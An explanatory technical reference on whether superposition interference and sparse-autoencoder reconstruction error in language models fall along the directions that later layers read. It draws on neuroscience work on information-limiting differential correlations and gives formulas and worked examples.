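# Measuring whether superposition interference and dictionary error align with feature readout directions

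## Features, readout directions and two kinds of disturbance

At each layer, a neural network represents its input as a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models treat the activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and look for directions in that space that correspond to properties of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Two kinds of disturbance can distort a reading along such a direction. Superposition interference arises because the network represents more properties than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Dictionary error arises when researchers fit a learned set of directions, called a sparse dictionary, to the activations and the dictionary does not reconstruct them exactly.

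The size of a disturbance is a poor guide to its effect, because each component of a later layer takes its input from particular directions. A large disturbance that is nearly orthogonal to those directions may matter less than a small one that lies along them.

### What a later component receives

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents with a variable strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear when every feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

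$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its write direction (the direction in which the activation moves when the feature grows stronger), and $b$ is a constant offset. The strengths can depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the step from strengths to activation is linear, and even that is a hypothesis about language models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some quantities vary along curved surfaces and that some concepts take up several dimensions.

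A later component has no access to the strengths themselves. It projects the activation onto a readout direction $r_i$ and receives a single number:

$$r_i \cdot x = a_i\,(r_i \cdot d_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(r_i \cdot d_j) + r_i \cdot b$$

The first term is the signal. The second is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other active features. The third is the same for every input, so the component can cancel it with its own constant. Shi and colleagues split the reading the same way, except that their third term is a residual covering whatever the features leave unexplained. This residual can vary from input to input, so a constant cannot cancel it. Most language models also rescale the activation before each layer reads it, in which case the formula holds up to the scaling factor.

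In a small example from the survey, three features lie in a plane, with unit-length write directions 120 degrees apart, and each feature is read along its own write direction. The overlap between any two directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, removes the two false readings and recovers the features' strengths exactly. If all three features are active with strength 1, each reading is the sum of a signal of 1 and interference of −1. The activation is then zero, as it would be if the text had none of the three properties.

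### Why interference cannot vanish for every feature

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Suppose $n$ features share $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$. The products $r_i \cdot d_j$ form an $n \times n$ matrix. If every feature had a signal and none suffered interference, the diagonal entries would all be nonzero and the rest zero, so the rows would be linearly independent and the matrix would have rank $n$. But the vectors have only $m$ coordinates, so the rank is at most $m$. Therefore, for any choice of readout directions, at least one feature has no signal or suffers interference.

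Shi and colleagues also give the size of the unavoidable part. If the write directions have length one, the sum of their squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of different features is at least $n(n-m)/m$. The three features in the plane meet this bound exactly, because their six ordered pairs contribute 1/4 each, for a total of 1.5.

In a larger example, with 16,000 features spread evenly in 2,000 dimensions, each pair would have an overlap of only about 0.02, which is nearly a right angle. Yet the squared overlaps of one feature with all the others would sum to 7. If fifty other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the typical interference is about 0.15, against a signal of 1. If all the others are active, it is about 2.6, which is larger than the signal. Superposition is workable because few features are active on any one input, a property called sparsity.

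*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two dictionary features as the product of three factors: the overlap of their directions, how often they are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features that never occur together have an effective interference of zero, even if their directions overlap strongly. When the product is positive, the two contributions reinforce each other, but Costa and Tolooshams caution that the sign alone does not determine whether this helps or harms the model. Their measure uses the overlap between write directions, $d_i \cdot d_j$, which stays the same if the two features are swapped. But what a later component receives depends on $r_i \cdot d_j$, which can be large in one order and zero in the other.

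### Reading directions, writing directions and virtual weights

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, layers pass information through the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the stream by one linear projection and writing to it by another. The two projections have separate weights, so a feature's readout direction need not match its write direction.

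Reducing interference is also a good reason for readout directions to differ from write directions. Take two features in a plane whose write directions are 60 degrees apart, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$. A component that reads the first feature along $d_1$ receives $a_1 + 0.5\,a_2$. A component that reads along $r_1 = (1, -0.58)$, which is 30 degrees from $d_1$ and at right angles to $d_2$, receives only $a_1$. However, $r_1$ is about 15 per cent longer than $d_1$, and it picks up disturbances at right angles to $d_1$ that a readout along $d_1$ would miss. With more features than dimensions, turning readouts in this way can reduce interference for some features but, by the rank argument, cannot remove it for all.

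The product $r_k \cdot d_i$ is a virtual weight, which is the strength of the direct connection between something that writes to the stream and something that reads from it later. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term for whole layers, where it means the output weights of one layer multiplied by the input weights of another. For two features, it is the dot product of one feature's write direction, after passing through any matrices in between, with the other's readout direction. Interference is the sum of the other features' strengths, each multiplied by its virtual weight to the component that reads the stream.

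Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that superposed features force the weights between them into superposition as well. Two unrelated features can have a sizeable virtual weight between them merely because their directions overlap. However, a component may also combine several features as part of its function. A detector for French recipes should respond to both "French" and "recipe", so it would be a mistake to call either contribution interference. The formula gives the size of every contribution from outside the feature of interest, but it does not separate useful contributions from useless ones. To make this distinction, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adds a condition about behaviour and reserves the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to what the model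 does.

A feature's effect on the output can depend more on which components read it than on what it appears to represent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two learned features that both respond to the word "green" and directly promote green-related words in the output. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature feeds later features concerned with hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the hex value of green. This example was hand-picked, and in a test on ten groups of look-alike features, another model was only modestly better at picking the one that would change the answer when given information about downstream connections.

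### Sparse autoencoders and their reconstruction error

In a trained language model nobody knows the write directions in advance, and researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time. It has two parts:

$$\hat{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat{a} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

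The encoder projects the activation onto one direction per dictionary feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero result by that feature's decoder vector and sums the products to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The decoder vectors serve as estimates of the write directions.

Training minimises the squared length of $x - \hat{x}$ while pushing most feature strengths to zero. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists two common ways to achieve this sparsity: a penalty on the total strength of the active features, or a hard rule that keeps only the largest few. The second method goes back at least to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013).

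The SAE's encoder has its own readout directions, which also differ from the write directions. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine similarity of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The similarity was lower for features with close neighbours, as one would expect if encoder vectors are angled to avoid interference. The gap varies between models. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report high alignment for SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models. An encoder direction shows how the SAE detects a feature, but the directions that the model's later layers read have to come from the weights of those layers.

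What the SAE fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error,

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

The squared-error objective counts a unit of error the same whichever way it points. It contains no information about later layers, so an SAE has no incentive to keep its error off their readout directions. (The error need not be equally large in all directions, since training removes most where activations vary most.)

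Even when an SAE's feature strengths are the best possible, its error can still affect a readout. Costa and Tolooshams show that, for a fixed set of active features, the best strengths leave an error at right angles to every active decoder vector, because adjusting a feature's strength would remove any error along its vector. They also note that this does not put the error at right angles to the encoder's directions, and the same reasoning applies to any other readout that differs from the write direction. In the example with two directions at 60 degrees, suppose that only the first feature is active and the SAE leaves an error of length 1 at right angles to $d_1$. This error does not affect a readout along $d_1$, but it changes the readout along $r_1$, which avoids interference from the second feature, by 0.58.

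### Putting the reconstruction in place of the activation

To measure how much the error affects the model's output, researchers run the model twice on the same ordinary text, first unchanged and then with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at one layer. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in the two runs. In the second run, the remaining layers work as usual, but a later component with readout direction $r$ receives $r \cdot x - r \cdot e$ instead of $r \cdot x$.

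There are two common ways to score the difference. The first is the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ its probability after the substitution. It is zero only if nothing has changed. The second is the change in next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next.

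If there are two possible tokens and the substitution changes their probabilities from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss rises by 0.15 if the first token comes next and falls by 0.29 if the second does. Changes in the loss can therefore cancel out when averaged, while the KL divergence is positive whenever the probabilities change, whether or not the prediction improves.

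The direction of a disturbance also matters at the output. For small changes, the KL divergence is roughly half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If a disturbance raises every token's score by the same amount, this variance is zero and the output probabilities don't change. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the approximation to estimate the effect of deleting a single connection.

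Shi and colleagues treat a successful substitution as evidence that the reconstruction preserves behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that it faithfully describes how the model computes its answer. The test also gives a single score for all later components together, so a large error that lies mostly outside the readout directions can get the same score as a small error that lies along them.

### Separating the two disturbances

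Interference comes from the network's own features and is present on every run. Training has adapted the later layers to it, through nonlinearities that discard small false readings and readout directions that avoid the worst overlaps. Reconstruction error comes from the dictionary, which is not part of the network. It affects the network only when someone replaces activations with their reconstructions, so the later layers had no chance to adapt to it during training.

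Interference and dictionary error can each occur without the other. When all three features in the plane are active at equal strength, interference cancels every signal and the activation is zero, so an SAE with no active features and zero offsets reconstructs it perfectly. If a network's features all have perpendicular directions and each is read along its own write direction, there is no interference, but an SAE that has failed to learn one of the features will still leave a large error whenever that feature is active.

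Interference can contribute to the reconstruction error $e$. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out that even with a perfect dictionary, projecting the activation onto each dictionary direction mixes a feature's own strength with contributions from its neighbours. An encoder that fails to separate them estimates the strengths wrongly, and some of that mistake ends up in $e$. But this effect depends on the quality of the encoder, so a finding that interference barely affects a model's output would not make its SAE's reconstruction error harmless, and a damaging reconstruction error would not show that the model suffers from interference.

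Superposition interference and dictionary error can be measured the same way, by projecting each as a vector onto a readout direction. Some overlap will always occur by chance. A disturbance along a readout direction is most troublesome when it looks like a real change in the input. Neuroscientists call noise of this kind in the brain differential correlations. Does either disturbance overlap with readout directions more than chance predicts, and if so, does it look like a real change in a feature?

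## Noise that looks like a change in the stimulus

Neuroscientists have worked out when noise in a population of neurons is indistinguishable from a real change in the stimulus. For example, the neurons may respond to the tilt of a striped pattern. Their response differs somewhat each time the same pattern appears, and any brain area that reads them has to estimate the tilt from a single response.

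### Tuning curves and noise correlations

A neuron's tuning curve gives its average response to each value of the stimulus. For a population of $N$ neurons, the tuning curves form a vector $f(s)$, where $s$ is the stimulus value. The derivative $f'(s)$ contains the slope of each neuron's curve, so it points in the direction the average activity moves when the stimulus changes slightly. It is similar to a feature's write direction in a network.

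Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2016), in *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, use the standard model of a single response:

$$x = f(s) + \xi$$

Here $\xi$ is noise with an average of zero. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has each neuron's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. A noise correlation is the correlation between two neurons' responses over many repetitions of the same stimulus.

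*The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) uses "noise" for whatever varies between identical trials, including interference from neural activity unrelated to the stimulus, so the noise need not be truly random. In one example, identical neurons, each either active or silent, are used to tell two stimuli apart. If the neurons vary independently, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100 for 100 neurons and 1,000 for 1,000 neurons. If every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1, the ratio is 9 for 100 neurons and only 10 for 1,000, because averaging across neurons removes their independent noise but not the noise they share.

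Because these neurons all respond to the stimulus in the same way, a fluctuation that raises every response looks like a change in the stimulus. If half the neurons instead respond more strongly as $s$ increases and the other half respond less strongly, with slopes of equal size, a decoder can estimate $s$ by subtracting one half's responses from the other's. This cancels any fluctuation common to all the neurons.

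### Linear Fisher information

A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's response by a weight and adds up the results, giving $w \cdot x$. The weights $w$ have the same role as a readout direction. If $w \cdot f' = 1$, a small change in the stimulus moves the average output by the same amount, and the variance of the output, $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma w$, measures the error of the estimate. The weights that minimise this variance are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}f'$. Linear Fisher information is the reciprocal of the minimum:

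$$I = f'^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1} f'$$

An information of 25 therefore means a typical error of $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, in the units of the stimulus.

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, write the same quantity as a sum over the principal components of the noise, which are perpendicular directions in which it varies independently:

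$$I = \sum_i \frac{|f'|^2 \cos^2\theta_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its angle to $f'$. A component at right angles to $f'$ contributes no information, however large its variance, but a component with little variance can contribute a lot even if it is only slightly aligned with $f'$.

### Why noise along f′ sets a ceiling

Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, identified the pattern of shared noise that stops information from growing with the size of the population. They called it differential correlations. It arises, for example, if the stimulus value itself jitters by a small random amount $\delta$, with variance $\varepsilon$, before it reaches the neurons. The average response is then $f(s+\delta) \approx f(s) + \delta f'(s)$, so each neuron's response shifts in proportion to the slope of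 its tuning curve. If $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of all the other noise, the total is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon f' f'^{\mathsf T}$$

The added covariance between neurons $i$ and $j$ is $\varepsilon f'_i f'_j$, the product of their slopes times $\varepsilon$.

Let $I_0 = f'^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_0^{-1}f'$ be the information without the jitter. Multiplying the best weights for that case, $\Sigma_0^{-1}f'$, by the full covariance gives

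$$\Sigma\,\Sigma_0^{-1}f' = f' + \varepsilon f'\,(f'^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_0^{-1}f') = (1+\varepsilon I_0)\,f'$$

It follows that $\Sigma^{-1}f' = \Sigma_0^{-1}f'/(1+\varepsilon I_0)$, and therefore

$$I = \frac{I_0}{1+\varepsilon I_0}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{I} = \frac{1}{I_0} + \varepsilon$$

The best estimate has variance $1/I$, and the jitter adds its own variance to this. The information therefore never exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, however large $I_0$ becomes.

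With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the ceiling is 25. If the information would be 100 with the other noise alone, the jitter reduces it to 20. If it would be 10,000, the jitter reduces it to about 24.9. This hundredfold increase would cut the typical error from 0.1 to 0.01 without the jitter, but with the jitter the error only falls from 0.22 to 0.20.

Changing the decoder's weights cannot remove this noise. Any decoder with $w \cdot f' = 1$ has output variance $w^{\mathsf T}\Sigma_0 w + \varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$ term disappears only if $w \cdot f' = 0$, and such a decoder would not respond to small changes in the stimulus. Nonlinear decoders cannot remove the noise either, because a stimulus $s$ with a jitter of $\delta$ produces the same activity as a stimulus of $s + \delta$.

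We can expect such noise in the brain because, as *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* explains, a large population in the cortex often receives its input from a much smaller sensory population. Noise in that input passes through the same pathway as the signal, and the larger population cannot contain more information about the stimulus than it receives.

A decoder can avoid noise that is only close to $f'$ by relying on the narrow directions in which the activity varies little, but noise added at a later stage of processing makes the activity vary more in those directions. Zylberberg and colleagues compared two model populations of 100 neurons with the same tuning curves and the same information. One had differential correlations, while the other had shared noise in a slightly different direction. When they added further independent noise to imitate the next stage of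 processing, the population with differential correlations kept more of its information.

### Why such noise is hard to detect

Suppose 40,000 neurons each have independent noise of variance 1, and half have a slope of 0.5 while the rest have a slope of −0.5. With only this noise, the information is 10,000. Adding a fluctuation of variance 0.1 shared by all the neurons gives every pair a noise correlation of about 0.1, but the information is still 10,000 because the fluctuation cancels between the neurons with positive and negative slopes.

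Finally, adding differential correlations with $\varepsilon = 0.04$ cuts the information from 10,000 to 24.9, even though they change each pair's correlation by only about 0.01, up or down, and account for about 1 per cent of the total variance.

Measuring pairs of neurons would hardly reveal this, because even with 400 repetitions of the stimulus, the standard error of one pair's correlation is about 0.05, five times the effect. Moreno-Bote and colleagues expected real differential correlations to be similarly small and obscured by harmless ones, but found that fairly simple decoders can detect their effect on information. In the example, a balanced sample of 100 neurons would be enough to detect it, because differential correlations reduce the sample's information from 25 to 12.5.

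Another common test is to shuffle the trials, combining different neurons' responses from different repetitions of the same stimulus. Shuffling preserves each neuron's tuning and variability but removes the noise correlations. If information rises, the correlations were reducing it overall, but they need not have been differential. Zylberberg and colleagues modeled two populations, only one of which had differential correlations, and shuffling raised the information by about the same amount in both.

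*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* estimates the size of the limiting correlations in two brain areas from how precisely animals performed a task after each area was inactivated.

### Information and population size in mouse visual cortex

Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, looked for a ceiling on information by measuring how it grows as a decoder uses more neurons. They showed mice faint striped patterns moving in one of eight directions and recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process vision. The main experiment covered four mice and 16 sessions. They estimated how well a linear decoder could distinguish the two directions in each pair.

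Information grew more slowly than the number of neurons. After shuffling, it grew in proportion to the number, so noise correlations were responsible for the slowdown. To test for a ceiling, Kafashan and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\frac{1}{I_N} = \frac{1}{cN} + \frac{1}{I_\infty}$$

This is the formula for differential correlations with $I_0 = cN$ and $\varepsilon = 1/I_\infty$, where $c$ is the information that each neuron would add without the limiting noise. A plot of $1/I_N$ against $1/N$ should give a straight line, with an intercept of zero if there is no ceiling. The linear fits had an average adjusted $R^2$ of 0.999, and their intercepts were significantly positive in every session. A model without a ceiling did better on the shuffled data, so the method does not always find a ceiling.

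Kafashan and colleagues estimated that reaching 95 per cent of the information ceiling would take tens of thousands of neurons, out of roughly 283,000 to 655,500 in mouse V1. This is a long extrapolation from a few hundred. According to the formula, a population reaches half the ceiling at $N = I_\infty/c$ and 95 per cent at nineteen times that number. If 95 per cent took 20,000 neurons, the 329 neurons of an average session would contain only about a quarter of the maximum information. They acknowledge that information might start growing faster again in larger populations, and that only a recording of every neuron could rule this out. The stimulus directions were also at least 45 degrees apart, whereas the theory concerns small changes.

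The same recordings show that the largest noise components are a poor guide to the information. The principal components that held 90 per cent of the noise variance contained only 59 per cent of the information, and capturing 90 per cent of the information took about 87 per cent of all components. The largest components were best aligned with $f'$, but the small ones had so little noise that together they still contributed a great deal of information.

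### Pairs of neurons in the macaque

A more direct test is whether noise correlations follow the product of the two neurons' slopes. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* (Smith and Parker, 2021) applied this test to recordings from V1 and V4, a later visual area, in two monkeys. The monkeys watched four patches of random dots at the same apparent depth and had to look at the one that changed depth. Binocular disparity, a small horizontal offset between the images shown to the two eyes, created the depth. The starting disparity varied between trials across 13 values, which let Smith and Parker estimate each neuron's tuning curve and its slope at several points.

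For pairs within V4, noise correlations increased with the product of the slopes, as the theory predicts, but the relationship was very weak. The rank correlation was 0.07 just after the patches appeared and 0.08 later. The relationship was still highly significant because there were 20,034 data points (2,226 pairs at nine disparities each). The rank correlations were 0.03 and 0.05 within V1, and −0.03 and −0.02 between V1 and V4.

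Smith and Parker also calculated linear Fisher information with and without the noise correlations. Within each area, the measured correlations significantly reduced the information, but this does not establish that the information has a ceiling. For groups of neurons from both areas, removing the correlations made no significant difference when the correlations included slow fluctuations, over about 150 milliseconds.

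Within V4, noise correlations followed the product of the slopes more closely before correct choices than before mistakes. One might expect the opposite if differential correlations limit performance. Smith and Parker suggest that other noise correlations may have been weaker before correct choices, which would have made the differential ones easier to see.

### Bounded information and differential correlations

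Moosavi and colleagues dispute that information in mouse V1 has a ceiling of this kind. They used another group's recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice viewing patterns tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. The alignment of a noise component with $f'$ grew as a power of its variance, $\cos^2\theta_i \propto \lambda_i^{\gamma}$. A larger exponent $\gamma$ means that the noise components with the most variance align more with $f'$.

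Given how the noise variance was spread over the components, information in one mouse would reach a ceiling only if $\gamma$ exceeded a critical value of 1.86, but the estimate was 1.42. At that value, each doubling of the number of neurons would eventually raise the information by about 43 per cent, without limit. After a correction for the limited number of trials, $\gamma$ was below the critical value in all five mice.

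They also argue that a good fit to the ceiling formula cannot prove that a ceiling exists, because $\varepsilon$ is unknown and $I_0$ could grow in many ways. This objection applies to the extrapolation by Kafashan and colleagues, who compared several forms of growth for $I_0$ but only over a few hundred neurons. But Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate, since they assume that the same power laws hold in populations larger than those recorded. Their theory also leaves out the limit that the eyes must ultimately place on information about the stimulus. It is still unknown whether the noise in V1 imposes a ceiling at the population sizes that matter.

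Moosavi and colleagues examine the claim that only differential correlations can limit information. They point out that the original proof covered only specific covariance matrices. They prove the claim for growing samples from one fixed population, if information keeps rising towards a finite limit $I_\infty$ but stays below it. In that case, subtracting $\varepsilon f'f'^{\mathsf T}$ from the covariance, with $\varepsilon = 1/I_\infty$, leaves a valid covariance matrix, because the remainder is valid whenever $\varepsilon I_N < 1$.

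The claim can fail if the population itself changes as it grows, for instance when new neurons form. Information may then approach its limit from above, without differential correlations.

A single covariance matrix is not enough to establish a limit on information. Any finite population with positive information satisfies $\varepsilon I_N < 1$ for a small enough $\varepsilon$, so one can always split off some noise along $f'$. To show that this noise sets a ceiling, one also has to know that the information allowed by the remaining noise would keep growing with $N$.

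### Small changes and the whole range of stimuli

Linear Fisher information measures how well a decoder can detect small changes around one stimulus value. Mutual information measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about which stimulus, out of the whole range, produced it. Noise correlations can be harmful by one measure but not by the other.

In *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024) simulated two neurons with differential correlations of increasing strength. The correlations always reduced Fisher information, but strong ones increased mutual information compared with independent noise. They attribute this to the curvature of the response curve $f(s)$. Noise along $f'$ looks like a change in the stimulus only while the curve is nearly straight. A large fluctuation along $f'$ can move the activity off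 the curve, to a point that no stimulus would produce on average.

In the main comparisons, each neuron's noise level stays the same and only the correlation changes. Strong positive correlations then increase the noise in the sum of the two responses but reduce it in their difference. Recordings from rat retinas showed a similar benefit with moving discs as the stimulus. The noise correlations between neighbouring cells had the same sign as the cells' shared response to the discs and were comparably strong, and these correlations increased mutual information.

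## How to project an error onto what later layers read

The theory of differential correlations also applies to a neural network when the write direction $d_i$ replaces $f'$ and the readout direction $r_i$ replaces the decoder's weights $w$.

Neuroscientists usually ask what the best possible decoder could recover, and they can choose its weights after measuring the noise. But training fixes a network's readout directions, and they do not change when someone replaces activations with an SAE's reconstructions. An error that a better-chosen readout would avoid can therefore still disturb the network's own readout.

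### Mimicking a feature change for one reader or for every reader

A reader here means any later component that projects the activation onto a direction. If the reconstruction $\hat{x} = x - e$ replaces $x$, the reading along $r$ falls by $r \cdot e$. If feature $i$ instead became weaker by $c$, the same reading would fall by $c\,(r \cdot d_i)$. The error mimics the feature change for this reader if the two amounts are equal:

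$$r \cdot e = c\,(r \cdot d_i)$$

Many errors meet this condition, because adding anything at right angles to $r$ makes no difference to it.

Mimicking the change for every reader is much harder. If the rows of a matrix $R$ contain the directions of all later readers, the error has to satisfy $Re = c\,Rd_i$, which means that

$$e = c\,d_i + u, \qquad Ru = 0$$

The error must lie along the write direction, apart from a component $u$ that affects no reader. If the readers span the whole space, $u$ is zero. This kind of error is the counterpart of differential correlations.

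Suppose a feature has write direction $d = (1, 0)$ and two readers, A with direction $(1, 0)$ and B with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the feature weakens by 0.5, A's reading falls by 0.5 and B's by 0.3. An SAE error of $(0.5, 0)$ produces exactly the same activation as the weaker feature, so both readings fall by the same amounts and no later computation can distinguish the two cases. An error of $(0.5, -0.375)$ is longer (0.625 against 0.5), but it matches the weaker feature's effect only on A, whose reading falls by 0.5 while B's is unchanged. A component that received only A's reading would respond as if the feature had weakened, while one that combined both readings could detect the discrepancy.

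Dividing $r \cdot e$ by $r \cdot d_i$ gives the apparent change, which is the shift in units of the feature's strength. This corresponds to how neuroscientists scale a decoder so that $w \cdot f' = 1$. For the error $(0.5, 0)$, the apparent change is 0.5 for both readers. For $(0.5, -0.375)$, it is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. An error has the same effect on every reader as a feature change if the apparent change is the same for all of them and readers at right angles to $d_i$ show no shift.

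An SAE can leave an error along $d_i$ even when its decoder vector for feature $i$ is perfect. If it underestimates the feature's strength by a tenth, the error is $0.1\,a_i d_i$, and later layers receive what they would have received from a text in which the feature was a tenth weaker. A feature $j$ that is missing from the dictionary leaves an error along its own write direction, $d_j$. This error may affect one reader as a change in feature $i$ would, but it cannot do so for every reader unless $d_i$ and $d_j$ are nearly parallel or differ only along directions that no reader receives.

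The same test applies to interference if we replace $-e$ with the other features' total contribution, $\sum_{j \neq i} a_j d_j$. Several features together can mimic a change in another feature even if none of them could alone. In the earlier example of three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, $d_2 + d_3 = -d_1$. If the second and third features are both active at strength 0.5, the activation is the same as if they were absent and the first feature were weaker by 0.5.

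### Averaging the overlap over many texts

A single projection describes the error on one activation. To summarise errors over many texts, let $M = \mathbb{E}[ee^{\mathsf T}]$ be the matrix of average products of each pair of error coordinates. Then $r^{\mathsf T}Mr$ is the average squared shift in the reading along $r$. We do not subtract the average error first, because the later layers cannot detect a constant error and correct for it.

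With $m$ dimensions, the alignment index is

$$A(r) = \frac{r^{\mathsf T}Mr \,/\, r^{\mathsf T}r}{\operatorname{tr}(M)/m}$$

We constructed this index for this reference, and it is not an established statistic. The numerator is the error power along $r$, and the denominator is the average error power per dimension. The index is 1 if the error is equally large in all directions, 0 if none of it falls along $r$, and $m$ if all of it does. Its average over any $m$ perpendicular directions is exactly 1, so if it is above 1 for some of them, it must be below 1 for others.

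If the error in the two-reader example is always $(0.5, -0.375)$, the index is 1.28 for A and 0 for B. If it is always $(0.5, 0)$, the index is 2 for A, the maximum in two dimensions, but only 0.72 for B, even though this error mimics the feature change for both. A low index for one reader therefore does not rule out mimicry. One can calculate the same index along $d_i$ to look for errors that mimic a feature for every reader. A high value means that much of the error has the same form as a change in the feature.

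In a model with 768 dimensions, an index of 10 means that about 1.3 per cent of the error power lies along the readout. This could be harmless if the total error is small, which the index does not measure. Comparing the average squared apparent change, $r^{\mathsf T}Mr/(r \cdot d_i)^2$, with the feature's normal variation shows whether the disturbance is large. Error that is equal in all directions is also an easy baseline to exceed. A fairer, covariance-matched baseline uses random perturbations with the same lengths as the errors and the directional spread of real activations.

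The simplest statistic for a group of readers is the share of error power in the subspace they span. If $P$ projects onto this $k$-dimensional subspace, the share is $\operatorname{tr}(PM)/\operatorname{tr}(M)$, which would be $k/m$ for error that is equal in all directions. The statistic is useful only if a good part of the space lies outside the readers' span. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, examined the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for every token, in three small language models. In each model, the unembedding rows spanned every dimension, so the share would be 100 per cent for any error.

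We can still ask how strongly the readers respond to each direction. Let the rows of $W$ be the readout directions. The singular value decomposition of $W$ gives a set of perpendicular directions $v_k$, each with a gain $\sigma_k$ that measures how much $W$ amplifies it. With $e_k = v_k \cdot e$, the total squared shift in the readings is

$$\|We\|^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 e_k^2$$

In Xiao and Wilson's example, two directions have gains of 100 and 1, so errors of equal size along them contribute to the total squared error in a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The largest gain was 22.6 times the smallest in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 14.4 times in Qwen3-0.6B-Base and 79.4 times in SmolLM2-360M. In these models, an error along the most amplified direction would therefore add about 510, 210 and 6,300 times as much to the squared error in the token scores as an equal error along the least amplified direction.

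Gains alone do not show which errors dominate in practice, because an SAE may leave little error along the directions with the highest gain. Averaging over texts requires combining the gains with the measured errors, as in $\operatorname{tr}(WMW^{\mathsf T})$. Dividing this by $\|W\|_F^2\,\operatorname{tr}(M)/m$, where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the rows' squared lengths, gives the average alignment index of the readers, weighted by their squared lengths. If the readers are unembedding rows, one should first subtract the average row from each, as Xiao and Wilson do, to remove shifts common to all the token scores.

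Any single error score for a group of readers depends on how much weight each reader gets. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this for linear readers fitted to predict chosen targets. It represents the damage a reconstruction does to these readers as a matrix, which reduces to one score only after one decides how often each target matters. The method also fits separate readers to the original activations and to the reconstructions. A refitted reader can compensate for some errors that would disturb the network's own fixed readers, such as a constant underestimate of every feature's strength.

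### From projections to output probabilities

The statistics so far treat every shift in a reading as equally important if it has the same size. To weight shifts by their effect on the model's predictions, we can use the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the token scores, or logits. Replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ changes the logits by about $-Je$. The KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and cannot be negative, so its first nonzero term is quadratic:

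$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\mathsf T} J^{\mathsf T} F J e, \qquad F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $p$ is the vector of original token probabilities. Multiplying out $F$ gives the earlier approximation, half the weighted variance of the changes in the tokens' scores. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, prove an equivalent formula with a Jacobian that stops just before the unembedding, and show that the terms it omits shrink with the cube of the error's length.

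In the earlier example, where two tokens' probabilities changed from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.0205 nats and the exact KL divergence is 0.0216. Swapping the two distributions changes the exact divergence to 0.0226. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* notes that the two orders have the same quadratic term and differ only in higher-order terms.

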